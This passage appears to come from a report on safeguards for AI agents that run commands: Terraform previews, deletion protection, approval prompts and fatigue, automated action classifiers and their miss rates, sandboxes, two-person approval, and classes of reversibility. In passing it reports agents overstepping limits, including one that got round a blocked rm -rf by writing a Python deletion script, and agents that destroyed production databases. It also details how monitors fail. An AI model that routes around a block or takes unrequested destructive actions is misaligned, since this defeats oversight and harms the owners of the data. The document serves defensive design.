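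With `-detailed-exitcode`, Terraform returns exit code 2 for any successful plan that contains changes, whether it adds one server or destroys everything. An agent that checks only the exit code can't tell these apart.

Having a separate program read the preview is safer. Prisma 8 makes this easier by labelling every database operation as additive, widening, data or destructive. Its `db update` command stops if a change would destroy data, and a user who accepts the loss approves only the listed operations. Madden contrasts this with the older `--accept-data-loss` option, which allowed the command to destroy any data. A person can also read the preview, and people reject whole plans more often than single commands.

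### Deletion protection

Deletion protection blocks deletion of a resource until someone turns the setting off, whether or not anyone has made or read a preview. AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) states that it applies to AWS's website, command-line tool and API. Railway's 48-hour delay, by contrast, covered only the dashboard.

With this setting on, Grigorev's `terraform destroy` would have failed to delete the database. The command could still have removed the servers and taken the site offline, but he could have rebuilt the servers from his configuration files. AWS turns the protection on by default for databases created through its website, but Terraform users have to enable it themselves.

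AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* explains that a single command, `modify-db-instance`, turns deletion protection off without an outage. Grigorev acknowledges this weakness in his own setup. An agent that runs into an error often looks for another way to reach its goal, and Madden notes that error messages in older database tools even included the option for overriding them. Grigorev recalls reading about a Codex agent that couldn't use the delete command `rm -rf`, so it wrote a Python script to delete the files.

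Deletion protection therefore reliably stops an agent only if the agent's account has no permission to change the setting. Removing that permission also blocks ordinary jobs such as enlarging a database's disk, because they use the same `modify-db-instance` command. A team could let the agent propose those changes in a Terraform plan that a separate program applies. The rule for checking plans would then also need to reject any plan that turns off deletion protection, because the rule allows updates and Terraform treats that change as an update.

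Terraform has its own version, `prevent_destroy`, which rejects any plan that would destroy a particular resource. It is weaker because it exists only in the configuration. If an agent deletes the part of the file that describes the database, the protection is deleted too, and Terraform will plan to destroy the database. HashiCorp advises using it sparingly, since it makes some legitimate changes impossible.

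Neither setting protects the database's contents. An agent with the database's own password and enough permissions can still drop every table, even while AWS blocks deletion of the database itself.

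## Approval prompts and automated reviewers

With an approval prompt, the agent's software pauses before running a command and shows it to a person, who allows or refuses it. Because the prompt comes from the agent's own software, it works with almost any command, whereas deletion protection and plan checks exist only where somebody has set them up for a particular system.

The argument for approval prompts has three premises:

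1. The software can recognize a dangerous action in advance, so it knows when to ask.
2. The person has enough context to judge the action.
3. The person is paying attention.

If all of these are true, prompts should prevent most accidents. Crane would almost certainly not have approved deleting a production disk to fix a login problem in staging. Each premise holds some of the time, but the one about attention fails badly when an agent asks for approval often.

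### Recognizing a dangerous command

Software can recognize some dangerous commands by name. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code asks before running a command that it recognizes as deleting certain critical folders. It asks even in the mode that skips almost all other prompts, unless the user has switched this one off too. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar rule for the company's programming agent, Codex, which always asks before calling an outside app if the app labels the call as destructive.

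Checks based on names and labels miss many dangerous actions, however. Wisp's agent wiped a production database with a command called `diff`, which few people would put on a list of dangerous commands. A model that reads descriptions can do better than a list, but it also makes mistakes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model sort 120 tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting something, and then simulated a ban on each category. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rates on ordinary ones are probably lower.

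The alternative is to ask for approval of nearly everything. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Few dangerous commands can run without a prompt, but the person has to spot them among many harmless ones.

### What the prompt shows

Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and lists uninformative prompts as a factor in 31. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

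Suppose Ana's agent wants to clear its forty jobs from the cluster. A typical prompt would ask her to approve this:

`kubectl delete jobs -n vision-lab -l owner=ana-agent`

A more useful prompt would read: "Delete 40 jobs launched by your agent. Three are still running. Kubernetes cannot restore deleted jobs." A program could collect those facts from the cluster before displaying the prompt. Ana would then notice the running jobs and might remember the experiment she wanted to keep.

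Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the screen matters. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction that the user had stated. In one case, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file built from raw invoices. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

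| Screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the overall consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

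Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the range of plausible values includes no effect. Planted instructions had misled the agent in these scenarios, but a reviewer would face much the same question if the agent had made a mistake on its own. People took about twice as long to use the better screens and still approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests.

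Plain language also wasn't enough in Yan's main experiment, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet. People who had to approve every action let these seven through 40.4% of the time. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions automatically and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group let the seven through 46% of the time.

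Some of those approvals were probably sensible. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants allowed and many users would welcome. Deleting the timesheet is a better comparison for destructive accidents, and slightly more than a third of each group allowed it.

A third group could write rules in advance, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions, so being able to decide in advance gave them little protection.

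### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention caused by having to approve many routine actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

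In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they reliably did so, fatigue with routine prompts might not matter much, because they would still check the dangerous ones carefully.

Anthropic reported a direct test of this in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the prompt's text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its action classifier.

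The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier caught 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but those who had already answered 50 or more prompts caught about 5%. The classifier did equally well throughout.

Anthropic also reported that 800 commands were caught only by the classifier and six only by the tester. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
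|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a person to the classifier would therefore have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, and 110 would still have passed both. The gain was small partly because the testers caught so few commands, and partly because they tended to miss the same ones as the classifier. They refused 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If they had refused 14.6% of both groups, they would have caught about 17 of the classifier's misses instead of six. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that two reviewers provide less protection than their separate scores imply.

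The experiment has several limits. The testers worked on an artificial codebase, so they had less reason to be careful than developers with their own data at stake, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people and doesn't directly show anyone getting tired. Anthropic tested its own product and used the result to justify making it the default. The published comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

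These limits make the exact percentages doubtful, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Fatigue within a session doesn't explain it either, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on, perhaps because they had long been used to clicking through other prompts.

One response is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports modelling in which sending every risky action to a tiring reviewer can be less safe than sending fewer. Anthropic's figures allow a rough illustration. Suppose a session has 200 commands, one of them dangerous, and a person catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the software asks about all 200, the chance of a catch is

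(50 × 0.17 + 150 × 0.05) / 200 = 8%.

If the software instead asks about only 20 commands and includes the dangerous one nine times out of ten, the chance of catching it still rises to 0.9 × 0.17, or about 15%. Both results are poor, so asking less often helps only if the remaining questions also get more attention.

### Commands and plans

People seem to review plans more carefully than single commands. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the code and proposes a plan before it changes anything. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of prompts for single commands but reject 39% of plans.

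The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. The testers' responses to the planted commands are much better evidence, because every tester should have refused those commands.

The comparison with plans suggests that people readily disagree with an agent when the question is worth their time. Users see a plan once, before they get into the habit of clicking through prompts, and it describes the work in terms of what they want. By the time they are asked about a particular command, they may have answered dozens of prompts. It makes sense to ask people about goals, targets and limits, and to leave most individual commands to software.

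Users may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or does too much at once, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that an accident was prevented. No published figure shows how often people notice a destructive step in a plan. The plan may also not include the destructive step. The PocketOS agent, for example, presumably had no plan to delete a disk until its login failed. Plan approval therefore has to be paired with a check that the agent's later actions stay within the plan.

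People may also follow the agent's lead on larger decisions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) tested this with 50 experienced analysts, each of whom worked with an AI agent on a realistic study. Several decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favor. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This suggests that the person approving a plan should see facts from another source, such as a Terraform preview, as well as the agent's case for it. Because both options were defensible, the trial doesn't show that people would accept a dangerous plan.

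### How Claude Code's classifier decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier handles most approvals instead of the user. Anthropic described the classifier's design in March 2026. Actions that only read files skip the classifier, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo through version control. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools before they run.

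The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the one under review. The software removes everything else the agent wrote, so a claim such as "this target is definitely mine" can't influence the classifier's decision. The classifier is instructed to judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier has to consider what the script does, which a person looking at `python3 setup.py` can't easily do.

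The instructions also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user approves it. A question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't give permission to make changes. The default rules block more than twenty kinds of action, including changes to shared resources or jobs that the agent didn't create.

The software also removes the results of the agent's tool calls. If a user never mentioned job `abc123`, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or invented it. This is a weakness when the agent makes an honest mistake, because the missing results might show who owns the job. By contrast, OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that its reviewer typically receives tool outputs and some of the agent's messages. When Anthropic tried adding both, its classifier did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because the longer record was harder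 to read and repeated the agent's view of the task. Anthropic has since made at least one exception. The classifier now receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved code changes, so it can check what would be lost.

#### Two stages

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no on whether to block the action, and is told to block when in doubt. An action that passes runs immediately. If the first stage flags the action, the model reviews the same information again and reasons through the case before deciding.

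Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged later:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage can only reduce the number of blocks, because it reviews only actions that the first stage has blocked. Most of the actions it releases are harmless, which is why false blocks fall so far. But it also releases some actions that were correctly blocked, so misses rise. The resulting miss rate of 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number," corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

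In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent proposed a force-push, which overwrites the version on the shared server and can erase other people's commits. The user had agreed to the cleanup but not to that damage. In another kind of miss, the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

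*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the target or scale of an action vague, and found that it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. These tasks are much harder than ordinary use. A colleague who overheard only half a conversation would be confused in the same way, and clearer requests should help.

### Why most blocks are wrong

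A false-block rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but harmless actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that Anthropic's error rates apply. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 would be dangerous and 99,900 harmless, with these results:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 7 | 17 |
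| Harmless actions blocked | about 8,490 | about 400 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | about 1 in 92 | about 1 in 6 |

With both stages, the share of blocks that are correct is 83 / (83 + 400), or 17%. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, that share would fall to about 2%.

In auto mode, a blocked agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false block usually requires only one more attempt. Stopping work to ask a person about every block would be too disruptive, so the software turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the session.

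Sending every first-stage flag to a person would be a bad way to recover the ten extra catches. By the same calculation, the person would receive almost 8,600 prompts, of which 93 mattered, and would soon learn that approving is nearly always right.

The classifier still lets 17 dangerous actions through. Some would fail because the agent lacks permission, and others would damage something that is easy to restore, but the classifier can't guarantee either outcome.

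### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real use and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded each session's harm from 0 to 10, where 0 meant a fully reversible action on local files and 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. The percentages count sessions that scored 7 or higher, but Anthropic found a gap between the two modes at every level it tested.

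These sessions come from real work rather than an artificial setting like the tester experiment, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Users who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on production systems, where mistakes are more likely to be serious. They may also have had different habits or worked on older projects with worse safeguards.

Counting only flagged sessions can also make equally safe modes look different. Suppose users ran 10,000 sessions in each mode and six in each caused serious harm. If the safety system flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares would be 6% and 2.4%. These numbers are invented, but the published percentages can't rule out the same effect. The published percentages are consistent with the tester experiment and modestly strengthen the case for the classifier,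 but they don't show how much harm it prevents.

### Codex's sandbox and reviewer

OpenAI's Codex relies more on limiting what the agent can do before anyone has to review it. OpenAI separates the sandbox mode, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it has to ask. A sandbox is a restricted area that the computer's operating system enforces. By default, Codex can change files only in its workspace, essentially the current project folder, and has no network access. Users can combine the settings in several ways:

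| Setting | What Codex can do without approval | When it needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files | Asks the user |
| Auto | Read, edit and run commands in the workspace | Asks the user |
| Untrusted commands | Edit files and run reading commands known to be safe | Asks the user |
| Auto-review | The same as Auto | A second model decides |
| Workspace only, never ask | Work within the sandbox | Has to manage without |
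| Full access | Anything | No sandbox and no approvals |

Codex recommends the Auto setting for folders under version control and read-only for other folders, so the agent has more freedom where the user can undo its edits.

In Auto-review, the second model rates the risk of each request. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy permits them, while high-risk actions also need sufficient authorization from the user. The policy blocks critical-risk actions even if the user has authorized them. If the reviewer crashes or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

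*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates how an automated reviewer can reduce approval prompts, using 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user answered three questions instead of 720.

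Auto-review refused 90.3% of the overeager actions in OpenAI's tests, and Anthropic's classifier scored 83% on 52 actions. These scores don't show which reviewer is better, because OpenAI used invented cases and Anthropic used real ones. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security.

On shared infrastructure, whether a command is reviewed depends largely on the sandbox's network setting. Deleting a job on a remote cluster requires network access, so by default the command has to run outside the sandbox and is reviewed. If the user has turned network access on, the same command can run inside the sandbox without review. The sandbox may then protect the user's laptop well but do little to protect the systems the laptop can reach.

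### High-stakes changes and a second person

By December 2026, auto mode was the default for Claude Code in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. Anthropic still suggests manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. In an August article, it argued that the classifier outperforms people, but also advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March, it had written that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of such infrastructure.

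This advice is more consistent with the tester experiment than it first seems. The testers had to spot one bad command in a stream of prompts about someone else's code. A person who reviews one production change a week, with a preview of its effects and time to read it, has a much easier job. No published experiment measures how well people catch bad changes under those conditions, so the case for keeping human reviewers rests on what they know.

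People can know things that appear in neither the conversation nor the command. Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, acknowledges that the classifier may allow a risky action if it doesn't know enough about the user's environment. A database administrator might remember that a table nobody has opened since September feeds the annual accounts, but a classifier would have only the table's name, `tmp_export_2`.

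To keep such reviews rare, a company needs a narrow rule, such as requiring one only when a change would delete or replace something in production that the agent didn't create. An agent that writes and tests code in development wouldn't trigger a review on most days.

For the most serious changes, a company can require two-person approval before the change runs. Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles include the same idea as "separation of privilege," with the example of a lock that needs two keys. This step was missing in the Kiro case. A colleague might well have questioned a request to delete and recreate a live environment.

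With an agent, the process could work as follows:

1. The agent prepares the change and a preview of its effects but has no credential to carry it out.
2. The user who gave the agent its task reviews the preview and approves it.
3. A colleague who knows the affected system reviews the same preview independently.
4. A separate program checks that both approvals refer to this exact change and are recent, then carries it out.

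Many companies already require that the person who approves a change is not the one who requested it. If an agent requests changes under its own service account, its user can approve them and satisfy that rule, even though only one person has reviewed them. The program that handles approvals should therefore treat the agent's user as the requester and require approval from a second person.

A second reviewer adds the most when both people read carefully and independently. If each catches 70% of dangerous changes, both will miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If each catches 13.6%, as the testers did, both will miss about 75%. Real pairs probably do worse than this, because each person may assume the other has checked, and a misleading preview can mislead both. But the second reviewer at least hasn't spent the afternoon approving the same agent's commands.

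Two-person approval also fails when a second person is unavailable. A company may have only one engineer, or nobody else may be awake when the payment system fails at 3 a.m. For such emergencies, companies commonly keep an account that lets one engineer act alone but alerts the rest of the team and records every command. An agent should have no access to that account, because it could mistake a failed login for an emergency.

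## What makes an action reversible

Two-person approval is worth the delay when a change can't be undone, but it wastes time on a change that anyone could reverse in a minute. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart, because an undo command may not restore everything that was there before, or may restore it but disrupt a colleague's work.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a definition that software can apply to an agent's tool calls. An agent can restore the earlier state exactly only under three conditions:

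1. A version history, or a copy made beforehand, records the earlier state in full.
2. The agent can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway still held off-site backups, but only its staff could restore them. By the time they did, customers had arrived at rental counters that had no bookings for them. An audit log often has the same weakness, because it may show exactly what a record contained without giving anyone a way to restore it.

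Whether an action is reversible depends on its effects outside the agent. Software can always cut an agent's conversation back to an earlier point, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out, but that doesn't reverse the agent's changes to a database. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that few systems can undo an outside effect such as a payment or a deletion.

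### Five classes

When exact restoration is impossible, a later action can sometimes offset the earlier one, which database researchers call compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long operation into a series of short transactions and, if the series couldn't finish, running compensating transactions to amend the part already done. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* applies the idea to a transaction that appeared correct within the system but turned out to be a mistake for external reasons. Many agent accidents are like this. The PocketOS agent, for example, sent a valid command with a valid token.

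Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each:

| Class | Meaning | Everyday example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Reading a calendar | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | Editing a private document that keeps every version | Act, then tell the user |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Booking a hotel room with a $20 cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
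| R3 | Hard to recover | Locking an account that only the bank can reopen | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Emailing a salary list to a customer | Never act without explicit authorization |

If a call has several effects, the highest class applies. A tool that the software doesn't recognize counts as R4. The details of a call can lower its class only if they match a narrow form known to be safe. A database query that begins with `SELECT` doesn't qualify on that basis alone, because it can call a function that changes data.

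R3 also covers any change to access, passwords or availability, however easy it is to reverse. An administrator might restore a colleague's access in a minute, but the colleague can't work until then. The classes measure how far someone can recover from an action, and a recoverable action can still do serious harm before someone reverses it.

### Cases that test the definition

An agent that posts a public message can usually delete it, but Waghmare and Sufi still class the post as R4 because deletion doesn't reach people who have already read or copied it. If an agent closes the wrong bug report and the website emails twelve subscribers, reopening the report restores it but doesn't recall the emails. Their convention treats the emails as incidental and classes the action by the report alone, though a stricter reader would count the emails too. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary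 needs clearer guidance.

A refund is the standard example of compensation, but being able to issue one doesn't show that the harm is limited. If an agent wrongly charges a customer $900 and the customer's rent payment then fails, the refund returns the $900 but doesn't cover the landlord's late fee.

Sometimes the leftover is trivial. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool create a table with automatically numbered rows in SQLite, a small database program, and then dropped the table. An empty internal table called `sqlite_sequence` remained. SQLite creates it along with the first such table to store the highest row number used, and one of the program's tests confirms that users can't drop it (SQLite, 2004). Hardly anyone would mind, but the database isn't exactly as it was, so creating a table is R2.

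An ordinary Git commit appears to be a clear case of R1, since Git keeps the history and the soft reset command took the commit back. When the agent committed during an unfinished merge, however, the soft reset restored the branch and the files but not the markers that record which merge was under way. The next commit would then contain the combined files without recording that they came from two branches. Someone who had saved the markers beforehand could presumably put them back, so the result shows that the documented undo is incomplete, but not that the commit is irreversible.

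The same action can also belong to different classes on different machines, so a fixed label for "close tab" will be wrong for some users. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text typed into a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored text from a rich-text editor. Waghmare and Sufi tested one version of each browser, with somewhat different methods.

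### When a colleague edits after the agent

On shared infrastructure, other people keep working after the agent's mistake, and a perfect restoration of the earlier state erases what they did. Suppose a research group keeps its cluster settings in one file, with the GPU limit near the top and the dataset near the bottom:

| Time | Event | GPU limit | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Software saves a copy of the file | 8 | v3 |
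| 10:01 | Ana's agent, asked to raise the limit for one job, raises it for everyone | 64 | v3 |
| 10:20 | Her colleague Ben switches the group to a corrected dataset | 64 | v4 |
| 10:45 | Ana notices the new limit and asks for an undo | 64 | v4 |

The group wants a limit of 8 and dataset v4. No backup contains that combination, because the file has never held it.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to handle an undo request. The simplest restores the saved copy regardless of later changes, which here returns the limit to 8 and the dataset to v3. This undoes Ben's correction, and his next training run uses the faulty data without any error message.

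A more careful program restores the copy only if the file is still as the agent left it. At 10:45 it isn't, so the program changes nothing. Ben's work is safe, but the limit stays at 64 until somebody edits the file by hand.

The most elaborate method is a three-way merge. For each part of the file, let *B* be the text before the agent's edit, *A* the text after it, and *C* the current text. The program then follows these rules:

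- If *C* = *A*, nobody has touched this part since the agent, so restore *B*.
- If *A* = *B*, the agent didn't change this part, so keep *C*.
- If all three differ, stop and leave the decision to a person.

For the GPU limit, *B* is 8 and both *A* and *C* are 64, so the program restores 8. For the dataset, *A* and *B* are both v3, so it keeps v4. If Ben had instead lowered the limit from 64 to 32, *B*, *A* and *C* would be 8, 64 and 32, and the program would stop.

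Waghmare and Sufi ran each method in four situations on four versions of a text file, which makes 48 observations. The four versions always gave the same result:

| Situation | Restore regardless | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Changes nothing | Removes only the agent's edit |
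| Later edit to the same line | Erases the later edit | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |
| No saved copy available | Agent's edit doesn't run | Agent's edit doesn't run | Agent's edit doesn't run |

The number 48 is unremarkable, since these fixed procedures did what their designs imply. The table is still a useful warning about the first column, because many people mean restoring a snapshot when they say "undo." The tests also made the edits one after another, so they didn't cover a colleague saving the file between the program's check and its restoration. In that case, the careful methods could lose work too.

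A merge can succeed and still produce the wrong result. Suppose Ben noticed the new limit of 64 and, in another part of the file, enlarged his training batches to suit it. The edits don't overlap, so the merge would restore the limit of 8 but keep the larger batches, which would no longer fit.

#### A larger test

Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, studied the same problem in agents that modify their own settings and tools. In each of 300 simulated cases, the agent made a change, a legitimate change followed, and the researchers tried to undo only the first. They compared a full snapshot, a copy of only the parts that the agent had changed, and a recovery program written by a language model:

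| Method | Later change elsewhere | Later change in the same structure |
|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Copy of the affected parts | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Recovery program written by a model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

A change in the same structure might add an item to a list that the agent had already edited. The full snapshot was certain to fail, but the other rows are informative. The narrow copy beat the model's program, the method Sah and colleagues developed, and took less than a sixth of the space of a full snapshot. They intend their method for state that software can't simply copy and restore, but this test doesn't show whether it does better there.

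#### Undoing the wrong person's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tried six Git and SQLite tools in 16 situations, twice each. In one situation, an agent made a commit and then a colleague made another. The usual command to go back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. A program that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest did not proceed.

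In another situation, an agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Dropping the table restored the database exactly to its original state but destroyed the colleague's row. Software that checked the undo by comparing the database with a snapshot would report complete success. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery test must check both that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate changes remain.

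For a changed value in a database, there is a neat solution if software has saved the old value. On Ana's cluster, the undo could be:

`UPDATE limits SET gpus = 8 WHERE project = 'vision' AND gpus = 64;`

The final condition lets the undo run only if the value is still the one the agent wrote. In the tests, commands of this kind restored the right row, kept a colleague's edits to other rows, and did nothing if a colleague had since changed the same row. *Baseline* (2025), a design for versioning data that several people edit, follows the same rule. The software should also report when it changes nothing, or Ana will assume that the limit is back to 8. No check on values can detect that someone has decided to keep the current one. If Ben had looked at the limit at 10:30 and concluded that 64 was right, the command would overrule him.

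Other people and agents may also have acted on the mistake. If other agents started forty large jobs at 10:30 because the file allowed it, lowering the limit at 10:45 doesn't stop those jobs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents work at once, rolling back one may require coordination with the others, and it lists compensation among the problems not yet fully solved.

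### How far to trust the labels

Software can use these classes only if somebody assigns them to tools. Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. They labelled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. They considered more than half of the 203 tools that can change something to be irreversible in at least some uses.

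The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool's developers add hints about whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026). There is no hint for whether a call can be undone. A missing hint defaults to the riskier answer, and software should distrust hints from untrusted servers.

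Many tools have no hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, launched a random sample of servers and found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Each server provided hints for either all of its tools or none. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, found that some servers label destructive tools as safe.

To compare the two systems, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes. For example, a read-only tool became R0, and a destructive tool that stays within one system became R3. The translated class differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. It was higher for 85 tools and lower for 33, including ten labeled read-only in the hints but irreversible in the registry. For 20 tools, software that relied on the hints would have let the agent proceed where the registry required approval.

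The hints differ from the registry a quarter of the time, but Waghmare and Sufi don't conclude that the hints are wrong in all of those cases. The registry is a draft written with AI assistance, and nobody has established which label is right in each case. Some of the differences were also unavoidable, since no combination of hints translates to R2.

They are equally cautious about their human review. Sufi, a co-author, rated a sample of tools, and 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry. But an AI system had proposed 139 of the ratings, which he then approved in batches, so they can't show whether the registry is accurate. The sample also deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match rate from 51% to about 74%.

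The breakdown by class is more revealing than the total:

| Registry label | Tools rated | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The registry's labels mostly matched the reviewer's for harmless and irreversible tools. They differed for nearly all the tools in between, often because they were based on different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. The R1 row is the most worrying, because that label lets an agent act first and tell the user afterwards, and the reviewer placed 30 of the 31 tools in that row in a higher class.

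Yao and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they had two people check language models' labels. In 51 of 56 cases, the people agreed with the models on whether a tool was destructive. In the other five, the models had called an action destructive and the people judged it reversible or harmless.

An organization that runs agents does best to treat an R1 label as a claim to test on its own systems. Waghmare and Sufi's software can require a saved copy before an action counts as R1, and it assigns the higher class if the copy fails. The software doesn't make the copy or restore from it, and it can't confirm that the copy contains everything that matters.

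### Earlier work on actions an agent can't take back

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, worked on reversibility well before language models could run commands. A robot that knocks an object off its table can't continue practicing until someone picks it up. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two behaviors together, one that attempts the task and one, the reset policy, that returns everything to the starting position.

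Before each step, the reset policy estimates its chance of getting back afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent skips the step and the reset policy takes over. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of resets that needed outside help by 78% without making the task take longer. But the estimate is learned from experience, so the agent still gets stuck early in training. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) proposes learning reversibility from the order of events instead. If a vase goes from whole to broken but never from broken to whole, breaking it is probably irreversible.

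Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build the concern into the reward. At each step, the agent receives

*r* − *β* · *d*,

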